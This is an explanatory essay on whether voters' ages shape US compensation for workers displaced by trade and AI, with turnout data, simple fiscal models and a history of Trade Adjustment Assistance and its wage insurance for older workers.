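# Voter age and the politics of compensating workers displaced by AI

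## How old voters are, and why age could matter for compensating job loss

A displaced worker is someone who loses a job through no fault of their own, because of imports, a plant closure or a machine. Compensation is money or services that a government gives such workers when others gained from the change that ended their jobs. The usual argument for compensation is that trade and new technology make a country richer as a whole, so the winners could cover the losers' losses and still come out ahead. Governments in the United States and Europe have often promised compensation but delivered it unevenly. Artificial intelligence has revived the question, and members of Congress introduced bills on it in 2025 and 2026.

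Help for displaced workers can take several forms. Unemployment insurance makes temporary payments to people who have lost a job and have enough work history to qualify; in the US, the states run it under federal rules. Trade Adjustment Assistance (TAA), a US programme that dates from 1962 and has taken no new workers since July 2022, gave income support and training to workers who lost their jobs to trade. Wage insurance temporarily pays part of the gap between an old wage and a lower new one. Disability insurance, a Social Security benefit, pays workers below retirement age whom the government judges unable to work. It wasn't designed to compensate for job loss, but it can end up serving that purpose. Early retirement schemes support older workers between their last job and their normal pension. Some proposals would pay everyone, whether or not they have lost a job.

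Voters' age is one common explanation for why some displaced workers get generous help and others get very little. Older people vote more than the young, so politicians who want votes should care more about losses that fall on the old and hesitate to tax them to help the young. Pocasangre and Wahl (2025), in *The Age Divide*, cite several studies in which public policy favours older voters at the expense of younger ones, and another in which higher youth turnout led to more spending on higher education. The age gap is a large part of their case for proportional representation, which is a reason for some caution. Researchers have also tested across countries whether an ageing population changes what governments spend. The basic facts about who votes, at least, are not much disputed.

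### The age of the electorate

The US had about 267 million adults in 2024, of whom about 61 million, or 23 per cent, were 65 or older, according to Census Bureau estimates. Adults under 30 were 20 per cent of those old enough to vote but only 15 per cent of those who voted that year, according to the Pew Research Center study *Behind Trump’s 2024 Victory, a More Racially and Ethnically Diverse Voter Coalition* (Hartig, Keeter and colleagues, 2025). People aged 50 and over cast 56 per cent of the votes. The age mix of voters was roughly the same in 2016 and 2020.

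Turnout in 2024 was 64 per cent overall, and under-30s made up 30 per cent of those who did not vote. Those figures imply that about 47 per cent of under-30s voted, compared with about 68 per cent of people aged 30 and over. Pocasangre and Wahl report the same 47 per cent, down from 50 per cent in 2020, using a different source, CIRCLE, a research centre at Tufts University that studies young people's civic engagement.

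The turnout gap between young and old widens in midterm elections. In 2022 only 26 per cent of eligible citizens under 30 voted, compared with 64 per cent of those over 60, according to the political scientist David Hopkins, quoted in Political Wire's *The ‘Almost Young’ May Decide This Election* (2026). A CIRCLE researcher's Fortune article, *Gen Z voters broke for Democrats 66% to 31% in the midterms* (2026), put youth turnout in November 2026 at 27 per cent, the second-highest for a midterm in thirty years. That is about 13 million ballots, based on the 49 million eligible young people counted in Stetkiewicz and Searles's *49 Million Young People Will Be Eligible to Vote* (2026). Even so, CIRCLE's *The Youth Vote in 2026* (2026) reports that under-30s cast only about 10 per cent of all votes, slightly less than their 12 per cent in 2022. Young people's share of the vote can fall even when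 their turnout is high if other age groups also turn out heavily.

A single election understates the difference, because older people are also the ones who keep coming back. Hartig and colleagues followed the same citizens through the elections of 2020, 2022 and 2024:

| Age in 2024 | Voted in none of the three | Voted in all three |
|---|---|---|
| 22–29 | 41% | 16% |
| 30–49 | 30% | 32% |
| 50–64 | 20% | 49% |
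| 65 and over | 15% | 63% |

Pocasangre and Wahl note that primary voters are older than general-election voters, and that campaign donors are older than people who do not give. A member of Congress who worries mainly about a primary therefore faces older voters than any of the figures above indicate.

Party preference also varies with age, though less consistently. In 2024 voters under 50 favoured Kamala Harris by 7 points, while 54 per cent of those 50 and over chose Donald Trump. In the House elections of November 2026, according to CIRCLE's election-night figures, Democrats won voters under 30 by 71 to 25 and took 59 per cent of those aged 30 to 44. Voters aged 45 to 64 favoured Democrats by 49 to 48, and those 65 and over favoured Republicans by 51 to 47. Keisling (2026), in *Voting*, credits the 45-to-64 group with making the Democratic landslide possible, which is plausible because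 the group is large and almost evenly divided.

The two parties' voters differ in age much less than people tend to assume. Most of each candidate's voters in 2024 were 50 or over, at 60 per cent for Trump and 52 per cent for Harris. Party preference can change quickly, as it did among under-30s, whose Democratic lead grew from 14 points in the 2024 House vote to 46 points two years later. The electorate's age composition barely changes over a few years, so it is unlikely to be the reason a compensation programme opens or closes in that time.

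### Why surveys of voters disagree

Ballots are secret and don't record voters' ages, so every figure for party preference by age comes from a survey, and the surveys can differ a lot. *The Youth Are Swinging Against the GOP* (Hopkins, 2026) puts Harris's 2024 lead among voters under 30 at 11 points in the exit polls and 19 points in Pew's data. CIRCLE mentions other data with a lead of only 4 points, which is consistent with AP VoteCast, a large Associated Press survey in which Trump won nearly half of that age group.

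A traditional exit poll interviews people as they leave the polling place, which worked well when nearly everyone voted in person on Election Day. Early, absentee and mail ballots made up 40 per cent of the total in 2018, 72 per cent in 2020 and 62 per cent in 2024, according to the AP-NORC research centre (2025). In 2026 only 39 per cent of young voters cast a ballot on Election Day, according to CIRCLE's *60% of Youth Voted Early or By Mail in the 2026 Midterms* (2026). Exit pollsters have to reach early and mail voters by other means. VoteCast, which AP-NORC ran from 2018 to 2024, instead surveyed voters and nonvoters wherever they were.

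For 2026 the two operations merged. SSRS (2026), a polling company, now runs a single Voter Poll for the Associated Press and the main television networks. It combines mailed invitations, phone and text interviews, online panels and some interviews at polling places, and it checks respondents against state voter rolls unless it interviews them as they leave the polling place. The "AP Voter Poll" and the "exit polls" that CBS News (2026) published are therefore the same data under two names, so agreement between them does not independently confirm a result. Mesa (2026), in *How Republicans got swept away by the blue tsunami in six charts*, reports that the poll sampled about 79,500 people between 19 October and 3 November, with a margin of error of 0.6 points. Mesa also warns that comparisons with the 2024 exit poll are estimates, because the method and the electorate both changed.

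Validated-voter studies, such as Pew's, are slower and probably better on turnout. Pew asks members of a standing panel whether they voted, then looks each one up in three commercial files built from official turnout records. Anyone who reports voting but has no record of it in any file counts as a nonvoter. For 2024 Pew matched 94 per cent of 8,942 citizens. Checking the files removes people who falsely say they voted, a well-known problem in ordinary surveys, but may also miss some young voters, who move house more often and are harder to match. The files do not record whom anyone voted for, so party choice is still self-reported.

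Estimates of the youth vote still differ in 2026. The CIRCLE researcher who gave the 27 per cent turnout figure put the youth vote at 66 to 31, not 71 to 25. Mesa gives the Voter Poll's margins as 35 points among men under 30 and 57 among women under 30, which fit the larger lead. An error of ten points in the youth margin is therefore quite possible, but no method reverses the order of turnout by age.

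### How turnout moves the median voter

The median voter is the one in the middle when voters are ordered by age or by preference. In a head-to-head vote on a single dimension, the option the median voter likes best beats any other, so a candidate who wants a majority has to win that voter.

If 30 of every 100 adults are aged 18 to 34, 45 are aged 35 to 64, and 25 are aged 65 or over, the median age is about 48, assuming ages are spread evenly within each band. The median falls after the 30 youngest adults and 20 of the 45 in the middle band, which is four-ninths of the way through that band's 30 years.

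If 40 per cent of the youngest band, 60 per cent of the middle band and 70 per cent of the oldest vote, there are 12, 27 and 17.5 voters, or 56.5 in all. The halfway point is 28.25, so the median voter is 16.25 places into the middle band of 27, at an age of about 53. Differences in turnout therefore raise the median voter's age by five years. The median age of actual voters in 2024 seems to have been similar. Since 56 per cent of them were aged 50 or over, it must have been a few years above 50.

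Midterm turnout raises the median voter's age further. With turnout of 25, 50 and 65 per cent in the three age bands, the median voter in the example is nearly 56. Raising turnout in the youngest band from 40 to 50 per cent, with nothing else changed, would lower the median by less than two years. Hopkins makes a related point about party strategy. Voters aged 30 to 44 were set to outnumber those under 30 by two to one in 2026, so even a large surge among the youngest would deliver a limited number of votes.

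### What a self-interested voter would want

Whether five years matter depends on what a 53-year-old stands to gain or lose. In a simple model, adults live from 25 to 85 and work until 65, with equally many people at each age. Each year a worker has a 1 per cent chance of losing their job, in which case the government pays them 15,000 dollars, so the average benefit is 150 dollars per worker per year. There are 40 working ages and 60 adult ages, so a tax of 100 dollars a year on every adult covers the cost (40 × 150 = 60 × 100).

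A 25-year-old expects 6,000 dollars in benefits over a lifetime and pays 6,000 dollars in tax, and so breaks even. A 53-year-old has 12 working years left, worth 1,800 dollars, and 32 years of tax to pay, or 3,200 dollars. The programme costs that person 1,400 dollars net. For a worker of age *a* the general formula is

150 × (65 − *a*) − 100 × (85 − *a*) = 1,250 − 50*a*,

so each extra year of age costs 50 dollars until retirement.

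Suppose instead that workers alone pay, at 150 dollars a year. Each worker then pays exactly what he or she can expect to get back on average, and retirees neither pay nor collect. Since most people would rather pay 150 dollars for sure than face a small chance of a large loss, workers should be mildly in favour, and retirees have no reason to object. The benefit and the risk are the same as before, but changing who pays has removed the conflict between old and young. Predicting the fate of a compensation scheme from the age of voters therefore also requires knowing who pays for it.

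The tax on everyone has less support in this model than such taxes have in practice. Every adult over 25 loses, so the tax would fail at any level of turnout. The median adult, at 48, loses 1,150 dollars, and unequal turnout makes the median voter's loss only 250 dollars larger. Several legislatures have paid displaced workers out of general taxes, which would not happen if voters followed only this kind of self-interest.

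Part of the answer is that the model discounts the future too little. People usually value money now more than money in thirty years, and the benefits arrive during working life while the tax continues into old age. If voters discount the future at 5 per cent a year, the break-even age rises from 25 to about 48. The median adult is that age and so is indifferent, while the median voter, who is 53, still loses about 250 dollars. Turnout decides the outcome only in close cases like this.

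The length of the programme matters too. Suppose it closes after ten years, tax and benefit together, with no discounting:

| Age today | 100 dollars from every adult, permanent | 150 dollars from workers only | 100 dollars from every adult, for ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0 | 0 | +500 |
| 48 | −1,150 | 0 | +500 |
| 53 | −1,400 | 0 | +500 |
| 65 | −2,000 | 0 | −1,000 |
| 75 | −1,000 | 0 | −1,000 |

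The 53-year-old now gains, because the ten years of risk and the ten years of tax both fall before retirement. The same is true of everyone up to about 58. Borrowing has a similar effect, because it leaves much of the bill to people who will still be paying taxes decades from now. An older electorate might well accept a temporary programme, or one that adds to the debt, but reject a permanent one that costs the same each year.

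In the model, every worker also faces the same risk of losing a job, which is doubtful. If job losses fall mainly on people in their twenties, as some of the early evidence on AI suggests, the 53-year-old collects less and has even less reason to support the tax. If they fall on workers in their fifties, as plant closures sometimes do, the 53-year-old can have reason to favor it. The model leaves out parents who worry about their children's jobs.

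### Explanations that compete with age

Voter age might have little effect on whether displaced workers are compensated. A governing party may instead direct money to its own coalition, meaning the voters, unions, businesses and organisations it depends on. If so, compensation should start or stop when control of Congress and the White House changes hands, even if the electorate's age stays the same. The Democrats' capture of both houses in November 2026 will be a new test of this explanation.

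Political influence depends on organisation as well as numbers. A few hundred thousand people with a union, a trade association or a pension fund behind them can get a meeting with a committee chair, which several million people with nothing in common except a lost job usually cannot. Organised workers are often older, so a programme that seems to favour older workers may in fact favour organised ones. Separating the effects of age and organisation requires looking at older workers without an organisation, or younger workers with one.

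A factory closure is also more visible than a slowdown in hiring. It happens on a known date in a known place, and local television covers it. But when a hundred firms each hire a few people fewer than they otherwise would have, nobody can identify who was not hired. Legislators respond more readily to losses they can see, and an agency can certify a closed plant far more easily than a vacancy that never appeared. This would favour established workers over new entrants regardless of how either group votes.

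Finally, voters have views about who deserves help, and these may not match their own interests. People tend to ask whether the person was at fault for the loss, has worked and paid in, and could realistically recover without help. A 58-year-old machinist with thirty years at one plant has a strong claim by all three criteria. A 23-year-old graduate who cannot find a first job has not lost one, and will often lack the work history that unemployment insurance requires. Of the rival explanations, this is the hardest to separate from age, because retired and young voters may both think the machinist has the better claim. The most useful evidence will come from groups whose age does not match how deserving they seem, such as older workers whom the public blames for their job loss or young workers whom nobody could blame.

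## Trade Adjustment Assistance, 1962 to 2026

TAA was the main American attempt to compensate workers who lost their jobs because of a national policy. It has served more than five million people since 1974, according to the U.S. Department of Labor's *Trade Adjustment Assistance for Workers Program FY 2023 Annual Report*. Congress usually created, enlarged or renewed the programme as part of a deal over something else, most often a law that made it easier to lower trade barriers. How well the programme did depended on whether its supporters had votes that a president needed for trade legislation.

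### The bargain of 1962

The first serious proposal for trade adjustment assistance (TAA) came from David McDonald, president of the United Steelworkers and a member of the Randall Commission, which Congress set up in 1953 to recommend a long-term foreign economic policy. McDonald proposed temporary aid for workers, companies and communities hurt by lower tariffs, arguing that a government should take particular responsibility for unemployment it causes. The commission rejected the idea in 1954 by 16 votes to 1 (Leibenluft 2026, *Lessons from past trade adjustment policies to support displaced workers*). It objected that the plan was too narrow because it would help only people who lost work to imports, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Trade Adjustment Assistance (TAA) and Its Role in U.S. Trade Policy*. Opponents of TAA and some of its supporters have made the same objection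 ever since.

John F. Kennedy, then a first-term senator, introduced a similar bill in 1954, and Hubert Humphrey introduced an identical one in the next Congress. Neither passed. Kennedy revived the idea in his 1960 presidential campaign, and it helped him win the endorsement of the AFL-CIO, the main union federation.

President Kennedy wanted more power to cut tariffs than Congress had given his predecessors, above all for negotiations with the European Economic Community. The Trade Expansion Act of 1962 gave him that power, and labour received TAA in return. Eligible workers could get free training, help with moving, and income support for a year, with another 26 weeks for those in training. According to the Congressional Research Service, TAA was the most controversial part of the bill. Republicans and some conservative Democrats in the House wanted a separate vote on it, but the House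 debated the bill under a closed rule, which bars amendments, so they had to accept or reject the tariff powers and the aid together. The House passed the bill by 298 to 125, although a majority of Republicans voted against it.

Over the next seven years or so, workers filed 26 applications and the government approved none. To qualify, workers had to show that a trade agreement had caused imports to rise and that those imports were the major cause of their job loss. Congress had tightened this wording during its negotiations, and the Tariff Commission, which judged the cases, read it even more strictly. Leibenluft also blames neglect by the Kennedy and Johnson White Houses. The first approvals came in November 1969, two years after governments concluded the Kennedy Round of tariff cuts, which the 1962 Act had made possible. Labour had given its support in advance and had no way to make the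 government deliver the promised assistance.

### Expansion and cuts, 1974 to 2009

Richard Nixon proposed in 1973 to shrink TAA and eventually replace it with better unemployment benefits for all workers. The AFL-CIO, by then hostile to freer trade, also opposed the programme for a time. But Nixon wanted new authority to negotiate trade agreements, and Congress granted it in the Trade Act of 1974. The act created what became known as fast-track authority, under which Congress votes on a finished trade agreement without amending it. In exchange, Congress raised TAA benefits, loosened the eligibility test, moved the programme to the Labor Department and required a decision on each case within 60 days.

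The government certified 1.3 million workers as eligible for assistance between 1975 and 1981, nearly 700,000 of them in 1980 alone. *A Brief History of the U.S. Trade Adjustment Assistance Program for Workers* (Guth and Lee, 2017) attributes the 1980 peak to the car industry, where an oil shock, a recession and small Japanese cars had cut demand for large American ones.

Ronald Reagan proposed cuts the next year, and Congress reduced the cash benefits and tightened eligibility through budget reconciliation, which lets tax and spending laws pass the Senate by simple majority. The administration also judged claims more harshly. Approval rates fell from 81 per cent in 1980 to below 15 per cent in 1981 and 1982, so many workers seem to have concluded that the programme no longer existed. In 1988 Congress made training a condition of receiving cash, which moved TAA further from replacing income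 and towards preparing workers for new careers. That approach suits younger workers better than those near retirement.

The later expansions followed the 1974 pattern, with one exception. In 1993, to help pass the North American Free Trade Agreement, Congress added aid for workers whose plants moved to Mexico or Canada. In 2002 George W. Bush wanted fast-track renewed, and Democrats insisted on a larger TAA in return. Congress extended coverage to workers at suppliers of firms hurt by imports, subsidised health insurance, and added wage insurance, a wage supplement for workers aged 50 and over. The Trade Act of 2002 then passed the House by three votes, with 25 Democrats in favour. If the larger TAA won over even two of them, the bill would have failed without it.

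In 2009, Democrats controlled Congress and the White House and put the largest expansion of Trade Adjustment Assistance since the 1970s into the economic stimulus act. The expansion raised most benefits and covered service and public-sector workers for the first time. No House Republican voted for the stimulus. In fiscal year 2010 the government certified about 280,000 workers, the most since 1980. In 2011, with Republicans in control of the House, Congress trimmed the benefits and removed public-sector workers but kept service workers, in a compromise that cleared the way for trade agreements with Colombia, Panama and South Korea.

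### How a worker qualified

Workers first had to qualify for TAA as a group, whereas a laid-off person claims unemployment insurance individually. The U.S. Department of Labor's *Trade Adjustment Assistance for Workers Program FY 2021 Annual Report* (2022) describes the procedure for the last fiscal year in which the generous rules applied most of the time.

1. Someone filed a petition with the Labor Department and the state governor. This could be two workers from the firm, a union, a company official, a state workforce official or the operator of a public job centre.
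2. The department investigated whether the firm had cut jobs or hours, or threatened to, and whether trade was responsible. Under the most familiar test, the firm's sales or production had fallen, imports of competing goods or services had risen, and those imports had "contributed importantly" to the job losses. Workers could also qualify if the firm had moved the work abroad or bought it in from abroad. Employees of a supplier could qualify if at least 20 per cent of its output or sales went to a firm with a certified group.
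3. If the department certified the group, each worker applied separately through a state agency or job centre.
4. The worker could then get job counselling and paid training. Income support began after unemployment insurance ran out, and could bring the total to about two and a half years for someone in training. To receive it, workers had to enrol in training by a deadline or obtain a waiver.

Training took 443 days on average in 2021 and cost about 13,700 dollars per person. About half of participants took training, a quarter received income support and 11 per cent received the wage supplement.

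The department approved about 79 per cent of the petitions it decided that year, so by then refusal was not the main obstacle. Many groups never petitioned. Kim and Pelc, in *How Are Workers Compensated Following Trade Liberalization?*, studied 36,646 petitions from 1990 to 2007, covering 3.2 million workers. They compared districts that faced similar competition from Chinese imports but whose members of Congress held different views of TAA, as measured by floor speeches and votes. Fewer people petitioned where the legislator was hostile to TAA, even among legislators of the same party. The difference was larger for petitions that workers filed themselves than for those that unions or firms filed. Local attitudes that shape both the legislator and the workers may explain some of this. Still, laid-off workers without a union might need their member of Congress to tell them about TAA, which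 a union officer who has filed before already knows about.

The resulting programme was much smaller than the problem. Leibenluft cites an estimate that the China shock, the surge of Chinese imports into the US, eliminated as many as two million jobs in the early to mid-2000s. Between 2004 and 2006, TAA covered about 130,000 workers a year, and fewer than 50,000 a year entered training.

### Why the coalition was thin

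TAA served five million people, but it was no group's first choice. By the 1970s unions were calling it "burial insurance" because it gave workers a modest payment after they lost jobs the unions would rather have saved. Unions lobbied to keep and enlarge it, but they cared more about stopping imports. Business groups and free-trade Republicans accepted it only to win votes for trade bills. Many conservatives thought it wasteful or feared that it would lead to more generous benefits for all the unemployed.

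William Reinsch, a trade specialist at the Stimson Center who has defended TAA since the 1970s, argues that the government failed to deliver the help it promised and that labour went on opposing trade agreements anyway. He thinks the programme no longer helps supporters of trade and that the government should fold it into unemployment insurance. This is a little too strong, since a few Democratic votes could still decide a close trade bill, as in 2002. But that leaves the programme's security dependent on whether the next trade bill needs those votes.

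House votes by party show how little the programme's support had to do with its merits:

| House vote (for–against) | Total | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trade Expansion Act, June 1962 | 298–125 | 218–35 | 80–90 |
| Trade Act with fast-track and larger TAA, July 2002 | 215–212 | 25–183 | 190–27 |
| TAA renewal, October 2011 | 307–122 | 189–0 | 118–122 |
| TAA section of the fast-track bill, 12 June 2015 | 126–302 | 40–144 | 86–158 |
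| TAA renewal in a separate bill, 25 June 2015 | 286–138 | 175–6 | 111–132 |
| Competition bill that included TAA, February 2022 | 222–210 | 221–1 | 1–209 |

Democrats backed TAA almost unanimously when it came up on its own or in a bill they liked. When it came with fast-track, most Democrats and two independents voted against the whole package in 2002, and most Democrats voted against TAA itself in June 2015.

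### June 2015

President Obama wanted fast-track authority to complete the Trans-Pacific Partnership, a trade agreement with eleven other countries. The Senate passed a bill that combined fast-track with a renewal of TAA. Most House Republicans wanted fast-track and disliked TAA, while most House Democrats felt the opposite. Republican leaders therefore held a separate vote on each part, and both had to pass for the bill to go to the president.

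The House voted separately on TAA and fast-track so that each party could supply the votes for the part it favoured, but both had to pass. Democrats could therefore block fast-track by defeating TAA, and unions urged them to. Obama went to the Capitol on the morning of 12 June to ask Democrats to support TAA. Nancy Pelosi, the House Democratic leader, then spoke against it, and it lost by 126 to 302. The House then approved fast-track by 219 to 211, but that vote had no effect because TAA had failed.

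More Republicans than Democrats voted against TAA that day, but it would have passed with the same 86 Republican votes if Democrats had voted as they did two weeks later. Republican leaders responded by passing fast-track as a separate bill. Once that bill had cleared the Senate, Democrats could no longer stop fast-track by blocking TAA, and on 25 June all but six of those voting supported TAA.

TAA passed in 1962, when the leadership refused opponents a separate vote on it, but lost the separate vote that the leadership offered in 2015. A compensation scheme is harder to defeat when it shares one vote with a bill its opponents want, though its supporters may then have to vote for things they dislike.

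The Senate bill had also covered part of TAA's cost with about 700 million dollars in Medicare savings. Democrats objected to taking money from a health programme for the elderly, and House leaders agreed to find it elsewhere. In this one case the interests of older and displaced Americans did conflict, and leaders of both parties settled the matter in favour of the old within days. The dispute did not defeat TAA, because the House had voted to replace the Medicare savings the day before it voted TAA down.

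### The lapse of 2022 and the attempt to revive the programme

The 2015 law renewed TAA for six years and scheduled its closure. On 1 July 2021 the programme reverted to narrower rules, and a year later it had to stop certifying workers unless Congress acted. Opponents could therefore end TAA by preventing a majority for renewal, whereas ending Social Security, which has no such expiry date, requires a majority in favour of ending it.

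The narrower rules alone excluded a large share of the workers the program would otherwise have covered. The U.S. Department of Labor's *TAA Termination Impacts* (2025) estimates that more than 40,000 workers lost eligibility because they worked in services or would have qualified through a finding by the International Trade Commission. It also estimates that about 23,000 production workers lost eligibility because their jobs had moved to countries without a US free trade agreement, such as China.

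House Democrats put a TAA renewal into their February 2022 bill on industrial competition with China. Republicans wanted a renewal of fast-track trade authority in return, as in earlier rounds. Biden supported TAA but did not want fast-track, and his administration had not asked Congress to renew it after it expired in July 2021. The two chambers could not agree on a trade package, and the semiconductor law that Congress passed that summer left trade out.

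On 1 July 2022 the Labor Department stopped investigating petitions. Workers who were already certified but had not yet lost their jobs also became ineligible, including about 1,900 at Electrolux in Tennessee and 1,400 at Fiat Chrysler in Illinois. By March 2025 the department had 1,147 petitions, covering 192,296 workers, that it had no power to decide. The petitions involved farm-machinery plants and textile mills, but also Google, Cisco and Wells Fargo. A petition does not prove that trade caused the job losses, and some of these would have been denied.

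Only a small obligation remains, to people certified before the closure, who can still claim training. According to the U.S. Department of Labor's *FY 2027 Congressional Budget Justification*, appropriations fell from $790 million in 2017 to $47 million in 2026, and the administration is asking for $28.8 million for 2027. It wants to serve workers hurt by trade through the general job-training system, without separate procedures. This resembles the Randall Commission's position in 1954. The commission's economist critics wanted broader help for everyone who lost work, while the budget document mainly promises better training and coordination.

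Representative Linda Sánchez, a California Democrat, introduced the Trade Adjustment Assistance Modernization Act, H.R. 7805, on 4 March 2026. The Office of Rep. Linda Sánchez's *Sánchez introduces bill to renew Trade Adjustment Assistance, help displaced workers* (2026) lists endorsements from the AFL-CIO and six unions, including the steelworkers, car workers and machinists. The bill would renew the programme for seven years and make it considerably more generous than before. Under the text in the U.S. House of Representatives' *Trade Adjustment Assistance Modernization Act* (2026):

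- A single worker could file a petition.
- Trade would only have to have contributed to the job loss, because the bill deletes "importantly" from the test.
- Workers could also qualify if their firm lost export sales or could no longer import what it needed, which would cover many people hurt by a tariff war.
- A worker within two years of qualifying for Social Security or a private pension could draw income support without training.

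Congress had removed a similar retirement waiver in 2011. Restoring it would make TAA a little more like an early retirement scheme.

All 29 sponsors are Democrats, and two are delegates without a vote on final passage. According to LegiScan's *Trade Adjustment Assistance Modernization Act* (2026), the House referred the bill to the Ways and Means Committee on the day Sánchez introduced it and has taken no action since. It will expire with this Congress in January 2027, and Democrats could reintroduce it once they control both houses. They would still need Republican votes to reach 60 in the Senate, unless they used budget reconciliation. They would also need the signature of Donald Trump, whose budget assumes the programme's end. He has relied on tariffs more than on trade agreements that need congressional approval, so Democrats have no trade vote to offer him in exchange.

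### An older clientele did not protect it

TAA participants were older than the workforce as a whole. The typical new participant in fiscal year 2021 was 51, compared with about 42 for the labour force, and had held the lost job for 7.2 years, compared with a national median of 4.1. Of those who left the programme in 2023, 54 per cent had been 50 or over when they entered it and 8 per cent had been under 30. *Older Workers*, a January 2026 study by the Government Accountability Office, found that people aged 55 and over made up 34 per cent of TAA participants in 2023–24, compared with 22 per cent in the general federal programme for dislocated workers.

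These are the ages of people who enrolled, which may differ from the ages of everyone who lost a job to trade. Younger workers find new jobs sooner and have less reason to sign up for a long programme. The figures for the final year also include people whom states contacted years after their layoffs.

If older voters protect the programmes that serve people like them, TAA should have been fairly safe. Its typical client was about two years younger than the median voter in the worked example earlier. Yet it closed while that client's age hardly changed:

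| Fiscal year | Median age of new participants | Workers newly certified | Appropriation (million dollars) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 51 | 96,202 | 640 |
| 2021 | 51 | 108,023 | 597 |
| 2022 | 53 | 25,099 | 509 |
| 2023 | 49 | none | 466 |
| 2024 | not available | none | 29 |

The longer history does not fit the age explanation either. The number of workers TAA covered peaked in 1980, when most baby boomers were still under 30, and the program stopped accepting new workers in 2022, when the electorate was far older.

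Age might have counted for so little for several reasons. TAA had about 21,000 participants in 2021, fewer than one adult in 10,000. A 53-year-old office worker or nurse had no reason to expect to need it, and retirees, who vote most reliably, could not use it. Participants who were organised belonged to unions rather than groups for older people, and the unions' priority was to keep plants open.

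The programme was also not particularly well suited to the older workers who made up most of its participants, and younger ones seem to have got more out of it. In 2023–24, 57 per cent of participants aged 55 and over used training, compared with 80 per cent of younger participants. About six months after leaving TAA, 88 per cent of those who had entered before age 30 had a job, compared with 55 per cent of those who had entered at 60 or over. Participants aged 30 or younger ended up earning a third more than in their old jobs.

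The dates of TAA's gains and losses match those of trade bills and changes in party control, and age does not help explain them. Age may still have had some influence. A similar programme for people in their twenties might have closed earlier, but no such programme exists for comparison.

### Whether the programme helped workers

Critics often said that TAA did not work, and for a long time the evaluations supported them. The most cited is a 2012 study that the Labor Department commissioned from Mathematica, a policy research company. It compared TAA participants with similar people who had claimed unemployment insurance but not entered the programme, and followed both groups for four years. Participants fell behind at first because they were in training while the others were taking jobs. By the fourth year they had almost closed the gap in employment and earnings, but they had not made up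 for the earnings they lost earlier, even counting the payments they received. Mathematica put the net cost to society at 53,802 dollars per participant.

That figure depends on the comparison group. People who enter a long training programme may have worse prospects than people who don't, in ways that data on age, schooling and past wages don't capture. If so, the study attributed to TAA difficulties that participants already had. The four years also included the Great Recession, when even people who finished a course could struggle to find a job. And Mathematica left out any benefit from making freer trade politically possible, which was why Congress created the programme.

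In a 2018 paper, the economist Benjamin Hyman avoided the selection problem by using differences in strictness among Labor Department investigators. Some approve many more petitions from the same industry than others do, and a group of workers gets its investigator largely by chance, regardless of how employable the workers are. Using 20 years of Census Bureau data, Hyman compared workers who had a lenient investigator with similar workers who had a strict one.

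Suppose, with invented numbers, that a lenient investigator raises the share of laid-off workers who enter TAA by 5 percentage points, and that workers with lenient investigators earn 2,500 dollars more on average over ten years. If investigators affect workers only by approving or rejecting petitions, the whole difference comes from the extra participants, and the programme raised their earnings by an average of 2,500 ÷ 0.05 = 50,000 dollars.

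Hyman estimated that workers who took part in TAA earned about 50,000 dollars more over ten years, after giving up roughly 10,000 dollars in income during training. They were also more likely to change industry and to move to places with better jobs. The gains faded over time only in states where training was short. Hyman concluded that TAA's benefits to society exceeded its cost.

Mathematica's result is an average for participants, while Hyman's applies to workers whose petitions were borderline enough for the choice of investigator to matter. Sánchez's office presents Hyman's 50,000 dollars as the average gain for everyone who went through the programme, which the method does not show. Hyman's is still the better study of whether TAA caused anything, because the luck of which investigator handled a petition is a fairer basis for comparison than the decision to enrol. Its long follow-up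 is probably not the main reason the two studies disagree, since Hyman found the largest gains in the early years.

Congress let the programme lapse four years after Hyman's paper provided good evidence that TAA could help the people it reached. It had renewed the programme in 2015 despite Mathematica's much less favourable evaluation in 2012.

### Whether compensation won votes

Politicians might care more about whether compensating workers wins elections or reduces opposition to trade, and three studies have tested this.

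Yotam Margalit studied how George W. Bush's vote share changed between 2000 and 2004, using TAA applications to measure where trade had eliminated jobs. Local job losses hurt Bush more when foreign competition caused them, Leibenluft reports, and the damage was greater where the government had denied a larger share of applicants. Officials might have favoured friendly counties, but Margalit found that denial rates were not higher in Democratic-leaning ones. It is harder to rule out that places with good unions or competent state agencies both won more petitions and coped better with layoffs.

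Kim and Pelc (2021), in *The Politics of Trade Adjustment Versus Trade Protection*, tested the theory behind the 1962 bargain, that people who receive compensation will ask for less protection. They mapped 25 years of requests for tariffs on foreign goods to the counties they came from. After allowing for how hard imports had hit each county, they found fewer requests where workers had a history of successful TAA petitions. Rejected petitions had no such effect, so the pattern does not simply reflect how many petitions a county files. It also held within the steel industry, which requests tariffs more than most industries. This is the best evidence that the bargain could work locally, even though national unions kept opposing trade agreements.

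Melinda Ritchie and Hye Young You found that in 2016 Donald Trump did slightly worse, in both the Republican primary and the general election, in counties where the government had approved a higher share of TAA petitions. Leibenluft describes the effects as statistically significant but modest. That is about what one would expect from a programme that reached so few people.

The studies do not quite agree on which party benefits from the aid. Margalit's result suggests that it protects whichever party holds the White House, which in 2004 was the Republicans. Ritchie and You's result is compatible with that, since Democrats held the White House in 2016. But Kim and Pelc found that successful petitions helped Democratic candidates specifically. If they are right, Republicans had little electoral reason to renew TAA in 2022, while Democrats had one but could not renew it without Republican votes.

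## Wage insurance for workers aged 50 and over

One TAA benefit, wage insurance, was open only to workers aged 50 and over. Congress created it as a pilot in the Trade Act of 2002, then enlarged it and renamed it Reemployment Trade Adjustment Assistance in 2009, which some summaries give as its starting date. If the age of voters influences how Congress compensates displaced workers, the effect should be easiest to see here, because the law set a minimum age.

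### The rules

The 2002 rules are in the U.S. Code's *Title 19—Customs Duties*. A worker had to be at least 50, belong to a group that the Labor Department had certified for TAA, and start a new full-time job within 26 weeks of losing the old one. The government paid half the difference between the old and new wages for up to two years. In return, the worker gave up TAA's other benefits, apart from help with health insurance. The group also needed a separate certification for wage insurance, and the department had to consider whether many of the firm's workers were 50 or over and whether their skills would transfer easily.

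| | 2002 law | 2009 law | 2011 law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum age | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Share of the wage gap | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Longest payment | 2 years | 2 years | 2 years |
| Maximum total payment | $10,000 | $12,000 | $10,000 |
| Highest salary allowed in the new job | $50,000 | $55,000 | $50,000 |
| Deadline for finding the job | 26 weeks | none | none |

The 2009 law also let people in approved training collect wage insurance if they worked at least 20 hours a week. The 2002 rules, including the deadline, came back in July 2021, and wage insurance closed with the rest of TAA a year later.

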